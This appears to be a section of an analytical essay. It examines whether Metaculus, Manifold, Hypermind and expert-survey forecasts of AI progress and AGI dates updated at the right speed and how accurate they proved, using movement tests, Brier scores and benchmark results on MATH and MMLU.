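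SimonM's post began with a Metaculus question about a wartime occupation, on which the forecast had fallen almost every day. Mantic Monday had asked why nobody anticipated the decline, and suspected that it came from the way Metaculus combines forecasts. If most people had entered 80% early on and a few newcomers entered 10% each day, the published forecast would keep falling slowly long after informed opinion had changed.

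To see whether this was common, SimonM took about 1,000 yes/no questions and checked whether a change on one day predicted the change on the next. Overall, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, contrary to the theory. SimonM attributed this to noise on questions with few forecasters, where one unusual forecast moves the figure and the next moves it back.

The largest questions did show some momentum. SimonM estimated by eye a day-to-day correlation of about 0.1, so a ten-point rise would typically be followed by a rise of about one point the next day. Over two days the effect was gone, and forecasts reversed slightly. SimonM was not fully convinced that the momentum was real and had little confidence that it applied to any particular question.

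This is mildly good news for the site, but it is weak evidence about the AGI dates, because a correlation between one day and the next can't reveal a drift that lasts for months. Forecasts on the AGI questions may also respond to news more slowly than those on a busy election question. The weak question's median shifts substantially only after about 41 new forecasts, and new forecasters have been joining at 32 to 36 a month. If returning forecasters made no new forecasts, a change of opinion could take more than a month to show.

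A correlation near zero is also not strong evidence against overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who gave every new signal somewhat too much weight. With 100 sequences of forecasts, their movement test detected this overreaction 62% of the time, while a test based on successive changes detected it 14% of the time.

### Grilo's study of 199 AI questions

In *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*, Grilo (2023) used the movement test. He collected 5,335 Metaculus questions on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. Of these, 199 were in the artificial intelligence category, and 50 of those had resolved. He measured movement only over the second half of the time each question had been open, because he expected early forecasts to be less reliable.

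| Average per question | All 5,335 questions | 199 AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Belief movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
| Fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Excess movement | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| Movement divided by fall | 1.25 | 1.52 |

The last row is the ratio of Grilo's averages, which is how Augenblick and Rabin calculate it. Grilo instead averaged the ratios for individual questions, which gave −3.92 for AI. That figure has no useful meaning, because a few questions whose uncertainty hardly changed can dominate the average.

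At face value, AI forecasts moved 52% more than they should have, compared with 25% for all questions. But he concluded that rational updating could not be rejected, since the average p-value was 0.41 for AI questions and 0.43 overall. I don't think this is strong evidence either, because he tested each question separately, and a typical question had a movement of about 0.02, far below the recommended minimum of 3. Tests that weak would miss most real errors. The AI questions have a total movement of about 4.4, just enough for a single pooled test, but he doesn't report one.

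Even a pooled test would have problems, because his collection mixes probabilities with numerical forecasts, such as dates or scores. For the numerical forecasts, he treated the forecast's position within the range that Metaculus allowed as a probability. But p(1 − p) does not measure someone's uncertainty about a number. Two people can both expect 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 when one is sure to within a point and the other has no idea. Augenblick and Rabin prove that without information about this uncertainty, no sequence of expected values is too volatile to be rational.

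The 199 AI questions were also not independent. Better language models would have raised many of the forecasts at once. If most started below 50%, one such surprise would create an excess on all of them. For example, a forecast that goes from 20% to 50% has a movement of 0.09 while its uncertainty rises by 0.09, for an excess of 0.18. Chance or a single piece of strong evidence could have produced the whole pattern. The AI results are therefore weak evidence of too much movement, and they don't show how much of it was unjustified.

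### Do forecasts that move more turn out worse?

Grilo also compared movement with accuracy on resolved questions. Among 1,374 questions of all kinds, those with more movement tended to have worse Brier scores (a correlation of 0.26). He had only 33 AI questions. For those, the correlation was 0.28 for total movement, which could easily be chance, and 0.36 for excess movement (p = 0.039). The excess-movement result was the only one of 17 AI correlations with a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

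In the comments, titotal pointed out that, at face value, this would make updating on Metaculus useless or even harmful. Dan_Keys suspected instead that the forecasts were already inaccurate before people updated them. Charles Dillon argued that surprising facts make people change their minds, and that questions with surprises are harder to predict almost by definition.

They are right that the correlation would appear even if everyone updated perfectly. Suppose many events each have a 20% chance, with no news until the outcome. When an event doesn't happen, the forecast drops from 0.2 to 0, movement is 0.12 less than the fall in uncertainty, and the Brier score is 0.04. When an event does happen, the forecast jumps to 1, movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.48, and the Brier score is 0.64. Excess movement and worse scores are therefore perfectly correlated in this example. Grilo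 measures movement only in the second half of a question's life, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since surprises can come late.

A fairer comparison would check whether the revised forecast scored better than the earlier forecast on the same question would have if left unchanged. His correlations can't show this. They do suggest that a forecast that has swung a lot deserves less trust, whether the cause is bad forecasting or a hard question.

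### Could anyone have exploited the fall in the AGI dates?

After the April 2022 drop, Yudkowsky complained that Metaculus forecasters were reacting to evidence that had not changed his own view at all. He thought slightly better reasoners spend their lives watching others update slowly in predictable directions, toward views they had reached years earlier themselves. One forecaster replied that predicting another fall was not impressive. He gave an 80% chance that the strict date would come forward by five years at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move back by five years at some point in that period, both of which can happen when a forecast is volatile.

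A follow-up comment gives two dates for the strict question, which otherwise has no readings from the summer of 2022: 28 June 2036 at one point in July and 30 July 2043 in September. The July date was 21 years earlier than the one at the end of March. About a third of that change reversed within roughly two months, so anyone who expected in July that the date would keep moving earlier would have been badly wrong by September. By the end of October the date was 2040.

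By March 2023 the forecast date had moved earlier again, and the steeper of the two lines that Gabe M fitted on LessWrong showed it getting earlier by 16 years per year. A forecaster who expected this trend to continue should have switched to a much earlier date immediately.

That forecaster would have lost, because the strict date moved earlier by only a year or two between 24 March 2023 and the start of 2025. At 16 years per year, it would have moved by 28 years, and at the 5.5 years per year of Gabe M's gentler line, by almost ten. The steep trend could not have lasted anyway. The date was about ten years away and, counting the passage of time, getting closer by 17 years per year, so the forecast date would have reached the current date within seven months.

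The fitted slope mostly described one or two large drops, and nobody could have traded on it with confidence. But its failure does not show that the earlier updating was efficient, because Metaculus offers little reward for removing a predictable drift. The site scores forecasts only against the date when AGI arrives, so someone who is sure that the median will fall next month earns nothing when it does. On Manifold, a trader could buy before the move and sell after it, but its copy of the strict question had only 23 traders.

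The forecasts on the weak AGI question look more like slow updating. Each dated reading between July 2022 and 24 March 2023 gave an earlier arrival date than the one before. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the implied probability of weak AGI by the end of 2030 rose from 58% in July to 68% on 9 December and 91% in March. Movement was about 0.06, less than the 0.16 fall in uncertainty, and underreaction produces this kind of shortfall. A rational forecaster would show the same shortfall if the news kept favouring early dates, as it arguably did that winter, so the drift alone doesn't establish an error.

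### The test applied to the strict question

The movement test requires the probability of a fixed event, so the table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 implied by each strict median. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, that probability is 1 − 2^(−d/r), where d is the time left until the end of 2040 and r is the time left until the median date.

| Day of the reading | Median date | Implied chance by the end of 2040 |
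|---|---|---|
| Around the end of March 2022 | mid-2057 | 31% |
| July 2022 | June 2036 | 60% |
| September 2022 | July 2043 | 46% |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 51% |
| 24 March 2023 | around 2033 | 71% |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 82% |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 79% |
| 4 November 2025 | June 2033 | 75% |
| Turn of the year 2025–26 | about November 2033 | 73% |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 76% |
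| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 79% |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 80% |

For a rational forecaster, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty on average. Here, total movement is about 0.16, roughly three times the fall in uncertainty of about 0.05. Nearly all of the excess comes from the first step, between March and July 2022. From July 2022 onwards, movement and the fall in uncertainty are both about 0.08.

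This match is fragile. With the end of 2035 as the deadline, movement since July 2022 is about 0.07, but uncertainty falls by only 0.02. Forecasters' real curves don't have a constant yearly chance, and the gaps of up to 21 months between readings could hide swings in both directions. The published median can also rise and fall because different people are forecasting.

More precise data would not fix the test. A forecast starting at 31% would need a total movement of about 2.5 to reach the single-question limit, about 15 times the strict question's total over more than four years. The slide in 2025 and the recovery by July 2026 seemed dramatic to people who follow these dates, but together they contribute less than 0.01 of movement.

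The question also hasn't resolved yet. If AGI arrives before the end of 2040 and the forecast jumps from 80% to 100%, total movement will be about 0.20 and the fall in uncertainty 0.21, which are nearly equal. If something suddenly rules AGI out, such as an enforceable worldwide ban, the drop from 80% to zero would bring total movement to 0.80. Whether the full record counts as calm or volatile therefore depends on the outcome, even though the revisions between 2022 and 2026 are the same in both cases.

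### Small, frequent updates

If the AGI questions can't be tested by their outcomes, the way people revised their forecasts may still indicate how good the revisions were. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. It measured how each person updated on half of the questions, then checked that person's accuracy on the other half. The paper's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the usual range.

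| Updating style | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent updates | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent updates | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent updates | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent updates | 0.432 |

The average participant made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points with each update. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points. People who made small updates had more accurate first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started out no more accurate than anyone else but improved as the question went on.

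Simply making smaller updates would not have improved forecasters' scores overall. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates made the scores up to 4% worse, while larger ones made them very slightly better. About 65% of participants would have scored better with larger updates.

Yet when the same researchers applied the Augenblick and Rabin test, they found that forecasts moved too much on average, and that people who made large updates were furthest from the rational standard. Forecasters who give too little weight to what they already know could produce both results, because they react too strongly to each new report but end up less certain than all the reports together justify. If AI forecasters do the same, their dates could move sharply after every launch and still lag behind the overall trend.

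These findings may not carry over to AI. The tournament covered 481 questions, half of which lasted 81 days or less, and participants learned how they had scored. Nobody has had such feedback on an AGI date. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold in areas where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, in which a few announcements carry most of the information. AI is at least partly like that. Minerva's score on the MATH problems in June 2022 alone justified a big change in any forecast of that benchmark.

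The findings also concern individuals, while the Metaculus dates are medians of a changing crowd. A jump of 29 points between March and July 2022 would be a large update for one person, but on the site it may have combined many small updates with the arrival of new forecasters. The surveys of researchers can only show infrequent revisions, however often respondents change their minds, so the 13-year change in AI Impacts' date doesn't show that they updated poorly.

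Metaculus encourages forecasters to reaffirm their forecasts, and its formula then counts an unchanged forecast as new. That makes sense if the forecaster has looked at the evidence again, but in the tournament, people who often re-entered an unchanged forecast were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did.

Large updaters in the tournament did badly mainly because their first forecasts were poor, and smaller corrections would not have helped. This suggests that the big revisions of 2022 may not have been overreactions. A crowd that moves from 31% to 60% in about four months may well have good reason to do so. The mistake more likely lay in the 31% forecast and in the years when forecasters saw little need to change it.

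## Whether the faster sources forecast more accurately

In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus community, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and the forecasting platform Hypermind each forecast the best scores any AI system would have reached on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. Hypermind ran the forecasting contest that Steinhardt had started a year earlier. Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) gives the three sources' medians. The table adds Hypermind's August 2021 forecasts for the same date and shows errors in percentage points.

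| Source | Day of the reading | MATH | Error | MMLU | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | August 2021 | 21% | 48.6 too low | no reading | |
| Hypermind | mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 5.5 too low | 72.5% | 13.9 too low |
| Metaculus | mid-July 2022 | 74% | 4.4 too high | about 82% | about 4 too low |
| Steinhardt | mid-July 2022 | 73% | 3.4 too high | 82% | 4.4 too low |
| Actual result | 30 June 2023 | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

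Hypermind's two MATH forecasts are the clearest case of a revision that made an AI forecast more accurate. The first, from August 2021, was off by 48.6 percentage points. The second, on the same question, came after Google released Minerva, which solved about half of the MATH problems, and was off by 5.5. A source that asked only in August 2021 would have had the larger error.

The 2022 tournament produced a similar result. In its first stage, which ended around the time Minerva came out, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would be above 55% in 2024. The record passed 55% well before 2024 began.

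After Minerva was published, answering later did not make forecasts more accurate. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but Minerva did far better on the science and mathematics questions, which make up a third of the exam. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for the following summer was lower, even though its contest stayed open until 14 August, about four weeks after he published this calculation. GPT-4's score was far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters thought likely.

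The tournament closed later still, on 31 October, by which time another Google model had scored 75.2% on MMLU. The tournament's participants forecast scores for 2024, so their errors can't go in the same table. On MATH, the AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, close to the 83% Metaculus had given in July. The superforecasters had the same information as the experts but gave the actual results less than half the probability the experts did. From July 2022 onwards, accuracy was more closely related to who was forecasting than to when they answered.

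Steinhardt made his forecast in one hour with his research group. Extending the recent trend on MATH gave 85.1%, but progress on most benchmarks slows after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the improvements that Minerva's developers had not yet tried also gave 71%. He expected less of a slowdown on MMLU. The trend with no slowdown was 15.5 points too high for MATH, but its 89% for MMLU was closer to the result than anyone's median forecast.

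His forecast and Metaculus's were not independent, because he raised his MATH median from 71% to 73% after looking at the site. His earlier 71% would have been closer to the result. GPT-4 was also behind both results, since the MATH record came from a version of it that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. The comparison therefore covers closer to one surprise than two. The newest information was also not public. One forecaster who entered both Hypermind's contest and the tournament later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before its release.

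### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed all its resolved AI questions. The 64 yes/no questions had received 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and the 88 numerical questions had received 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people. Metaculus scored the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that gives more weight to people with good records and makes the combined forecast more extreme.

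| Lower is better | 64 yes/no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Always 50%, or an even spread | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numbers. It treats every possible threshold as a separate yes/no question ("will the answer be below this?") and averages the Brier scores. With the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, F(x) as the forecast probability of an answer up to x, and y as the true answer, it is

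CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracket is 1 for thresholds at or above y and 0 below it. For someone who names a single number with complete certainty, the score is simply the size of the miss. A score of 0.096 is therefore as good as naming one number and missing by about a tenth of the range.

Both aggregates beat the baseline on numerical and yes/no questions. The community's margin is far too large to be luck on the numerical questions but only 17% on the yes/no questions, and people have argued about what the smaller margin means.

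An analysis from March 2023, apparently Grilo's, scored a subset of Metaculus's yes/no AI questions and found a Brier score of 0.237. This led to the claim that Metaculus was "near chance" on AI, because answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, only 0.013 worse than the crowd of thousands.

Metaculus replied that the full set gives a Brier score of 0.207. It also argued that a good forecaster can score close to 0.25 if the questions are hard. If an event has probability p and the forecaster says exactly p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 for any p between about 29% and 71%. In a simulation where the community's average probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

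That argument shows that the score is compatible with good calibration, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who forecasts 45% on every question, when 45% of the answers are yes, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.2475.

A score of 0.25 represents chance only for a forecaster who always says 50%. Suppose the community had said either 25% or 75% on each of the 64 questions. If its forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, it would be on the right side about half the time and average 0.3125. To score 0.207, it would have to be on the right side about 45 times, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries if the questions were independent. The forecasts therefore contained information, though the critics were right that it was not a lot, at least for someone deciding what to do about a single question.

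Comparing a forecaster with a constant 50% guess can overstate their skill when most questions resolve as no, because guessing 10% every time would also do well. This doesn't seem to be a problem for AI questions. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports another calculation by Grilo, in which a simple rule based on how earlier questions had resolved scored 0.248 on AI questions. Metaculus scored 0.160 in that calculation, so its record also depends on which questions and which aggregate an analyst picks.

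An earlier result looks better than either. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus ran with the AI Index, a project that tracks AI progress, from December 2018 to December 2019. The tournament drew 2,700 forecasts on 100 questions, and the community's average Brier score was 0.146. But many of the questions had not resolved by then, and those that resolve first may well be easier.

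### What the forecasters got wrong

An average score does not show whether forecasters expected too much or too little of AI. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, paid for 111 Metaculus questions in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. One of its staff looked at where each answer fell on the forecast's probability curve. If forecasters lean neither way, the answers should spread evenly along the curve.

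Over all 69 questions they did. The errors only appeared when he separated the subjects:

- Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of machine learning papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could be chance.

One reading is that AI systems were improving on tests faster than people expected, while the money and attention around them grew more slowly than expected. That would be the opposite of forecasters being carried away by demonstrations. The study gives reasons for caution. One computing question was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the count of papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines. Nearly all the questions also came due before or just after the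 release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. No one else had thoroughly checked the results.

A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Forecasters erred in opposite directions on benchmarks and publications, so the overall result depends on how many questions of each kind a collection contains.

Accuracy in the 2019 set was poor. The average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. A forecast spread evenly over the range would score zero, and about 30% of the forecasts did worse than that despite prize money. The answer fell in the lowest tenth of forecasters' probability distributions more often than in the next 40%, so when forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic.

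The study is also relevant to speed because it scored each forecast as it stood when the question closed. Some questions closed less than a year before the answer was known and others about two years before, and Open Philanthropy found no difference in accuracy. This finding may not conflict with the MATH example, where eleven months of news removed most of the error, because the accuracy comparison was between different questions rather than the same question at two dates. Forecasting later also gives little advantage on a question where nothing like Minerva happens.

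Having more forecasters did not improve accuracy either, within a range of 25 to 100 people per question. In another Metaculus series, a mix of the site's best forecasters and AI safety specialists had an average score of 1.766 on 11 numerical questions. The gap may be due entirely to the different questions, though it fits the pattern from MATH and MMLU that the choice of forecasters matters.

### Metaculus against Manifold

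According to *Mantic Monday 4/24/23*, Nikos Bosse compared the two fastest sources, Metaculus and Manifold, on 64 questions that appeared on both sites (not the 64 in Metaculus's own AI record). Metaculus had the better average Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and was closer on 48 of the questions. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the two sites were equally accurate and the questions independent.

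The scores are for forecasts in general, so they do not establish which site is better on AI. Bosse also did not adjust for Metaculus having more forecasters, so the result is weak evidence on whether markets are worse than polls. It does show that a faster source is not always more accurate, since Manifold's prices can move within seconds but were no more accurate than Metaculus's median, which needs dozens of new forecasts to shift. Bosse remarked that an ambitious Manifold user should write a program to trade on Metaculus's forecasts, which would help only if Manifold's prices did not already reflect them.

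Manifold was more accurate than Metaculus on the one AGI deadline that has passed. Its market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 stood at 29% at one point, while an earlier Metaculus forecast implied slightly more than 50%. Metaculus's question on weak AGI was still open in July 2026, so by its criteria weak AGI had apparently not arrived. That gives Brier scores of about 0.08 for Manifold and 0.25 or a little more for Metaculus. This comparison covers a single question, and the two sites' forecasts were from different days and used different rules.

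Most of these results are old. Since GPT-4, the evidence has come from surveys. Typical forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, but METR's measured task lengths almost overtook the expert panel's 2026 forecast within three weeks. No newer study appears to score Metaculus, Manifold and the panel on the same AI questions.

### The researchers' milestones

When Grace and colleagues published the 2016 survey, they pointed out that its milestones would eventually test the experts' forecasts. They knew that political experts had done worse than crude extrapolation in a long-running study, but they hoped AI experts would do better because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been remarkably regular.

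Six and a half years after the survey, the experts' forecasts seemed to have been fairly accurate. Their median answers implied that about nine of the survey's 32 tasks would have been achieved by February 2023. A careful count found ten, though different judgements could have put the number anywhere from seven to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying every predicted delay by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and dividing every delay by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

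So the researchers had the overall pace about right, but they were much worse at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI had achieved, would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, and the scoring rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which worsened their score somewhat. Still, six of the ten successes were among the 24 tasks they had given less than a 50% chance.

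Scott Alexander graded the same tasks in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for the magazine Asterisk. He counted six that AI had achieved earlier than the 2016 median forecast and six later, and was amazed that the panel had predicted the high school history essay for exactly 2023. For the 2022 survey, he counted nine tasks achieved early and none late.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks when the researchers answered. A program called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. AI systems had grouped unfamiliar objects and written simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, but the respondents forecast 2025 for both. AI Impacts had kept these tasks so that the questions would match those of 2016.

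One defense of the respondents is that the survey misled them by including tasks AI had already achieved. A respondent who sees poker on a list of future achievements may assume the question means something harder. Alexander responded with five tasks that, according to his judges, ChatGPT was the first to achieve, only months after the survey closed. The defense doesn't apply to these tasks, because AI had not yet achieved them when respondents answered. They included answering factual questions better than an expert and explaining moves in a game, and the median forecasts put them between four and ten years away.

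The tasks' detailed wording gives the researchers a somewhat better defence. A member of the AI Impacts team argued that language models did not meet the conditions for the two sorting tasks, which specified what the system was allowed to start from. Graders also disagreed about the essay, because the teachers who had marked ChatGPT's attempts gave them poor grades. But the survey asked what one of the best-funded laboratories could do within a year if it tried, so respondents did not need to have seen a finished product. These disputes also concern only two or three tasks, so they do not defend the researchers' answer on poker or most of their answers on the ChatGPT tasks.

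The tally of nine to none is weaker evidence against the 2022 survey than it seems. The survey's earliest median was 2024, and Alexander was writing in 2023, so no task could yet have been late. The 2016 panel's forecasts had had seven years to prove too early or too late. If a task has a median five years away and the same chance of arriving every year, it has a 13% chance of arriving in the first year. At that rate, about four of the 29 tasks still open would have arrived by the summer of 2023, and six did. The excess is hard to interpret because the respondents' own 10% dates were mostly later than that, and one model achieved five of the six. These points do not affect the evidence from answers about tasks that were already finished.

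Alexander suspected that the researchers were choosing delays that sounded reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, regardless of the year in which they were asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later, half as far as it would have moved if the delay had stayed the same.

His tables contain more evidence for this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. Eight tasks went from "ten years" to "five years", so their date moved only from 2026 to 2027. Numbers this round suggest that few people had worked anything out, even though the dates look stable and considered. If so, the accuracy of the 2016 panel was partly luck. Across the 2022 tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

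The 2022 respondents had six more years of information available than the 2016 respondents, but they did not know that AI had already done some of the tasks, which a web search would have shown. A later survey produces a more up-to-date forecast only if its respondents have been following the subject. Someone who builds vision systems for robots has no particular reason to know about poker programs. Metaculus forecasters choose their questions, so they can skip subjects they do not know about.

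### From short questions to AGI dates

These results don't show whether the AGI dates are too early or too late. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, which could mean their AGI dates are too late, but they also overestimated computing power and publications, which could mean the dates are too early. The answer depends on whether test scores are a better guide to AGI than investment and use, and much of the disagreement between people with early and late dates is about that question.

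In Epoch AI's survey on 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but not significantly. Epoch AI's explanation is that someone may expect rapid benchmark gains and still think these reveal little about human-level AI. Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was around 2031 at the time, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades, differ partly on this point.

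Questions that resolve soon would only slowly show which camp forecasts better. If the early camp gives a typical benchmark result a 60% chance and the late camp gives it 50%, the odds in favour of the early camp's view are multiplied by 1.2 when the result occurs and by 0.8 when it doesn't. Even if the early camp's 60% is exactly right, it would take about 114 independent questions to move the odds from even to ten to one. Only 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions, on all subjects, had resolved by mid-2025. If the camps make the same forecasts for the next year's scores, questions about those scores can't distinguish between them.

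Questions on which the two camps clearly disagree would be far more informative. If one camp gives an outcome 80% and the other 20%, a single answer changes the odds that one camp is right rather than the other by a factor of four. Such questions are more likely to be about AI doing whole jobs or speeding up research than about its performance on another exam, and they take longer to resolve.

Short-term questions can still reveal that a forecaster is not paying attention. If a group predicts that something will happen in five years when it has already happened, its answers are not tracking the field. Its AGI date therefore deserves less weight, though this mistake doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late. Alexander warned that people often hear that forecasts are unreliable and conclude that AGI must be further away, or nearer, depending on what they already thought.

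A good forecasting record raises confidence in a source less than a bad record lowers it. Metaculus cautioned that a strong record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Its forecasters adjusted to Minerva within weeks and were close on both exams a year later. For those exams they had a known starting score, a recent trend and a fixed test, but on the AGI questions they have to judge when a single system will pass a list of tests, with no earlier AGI to learn from.
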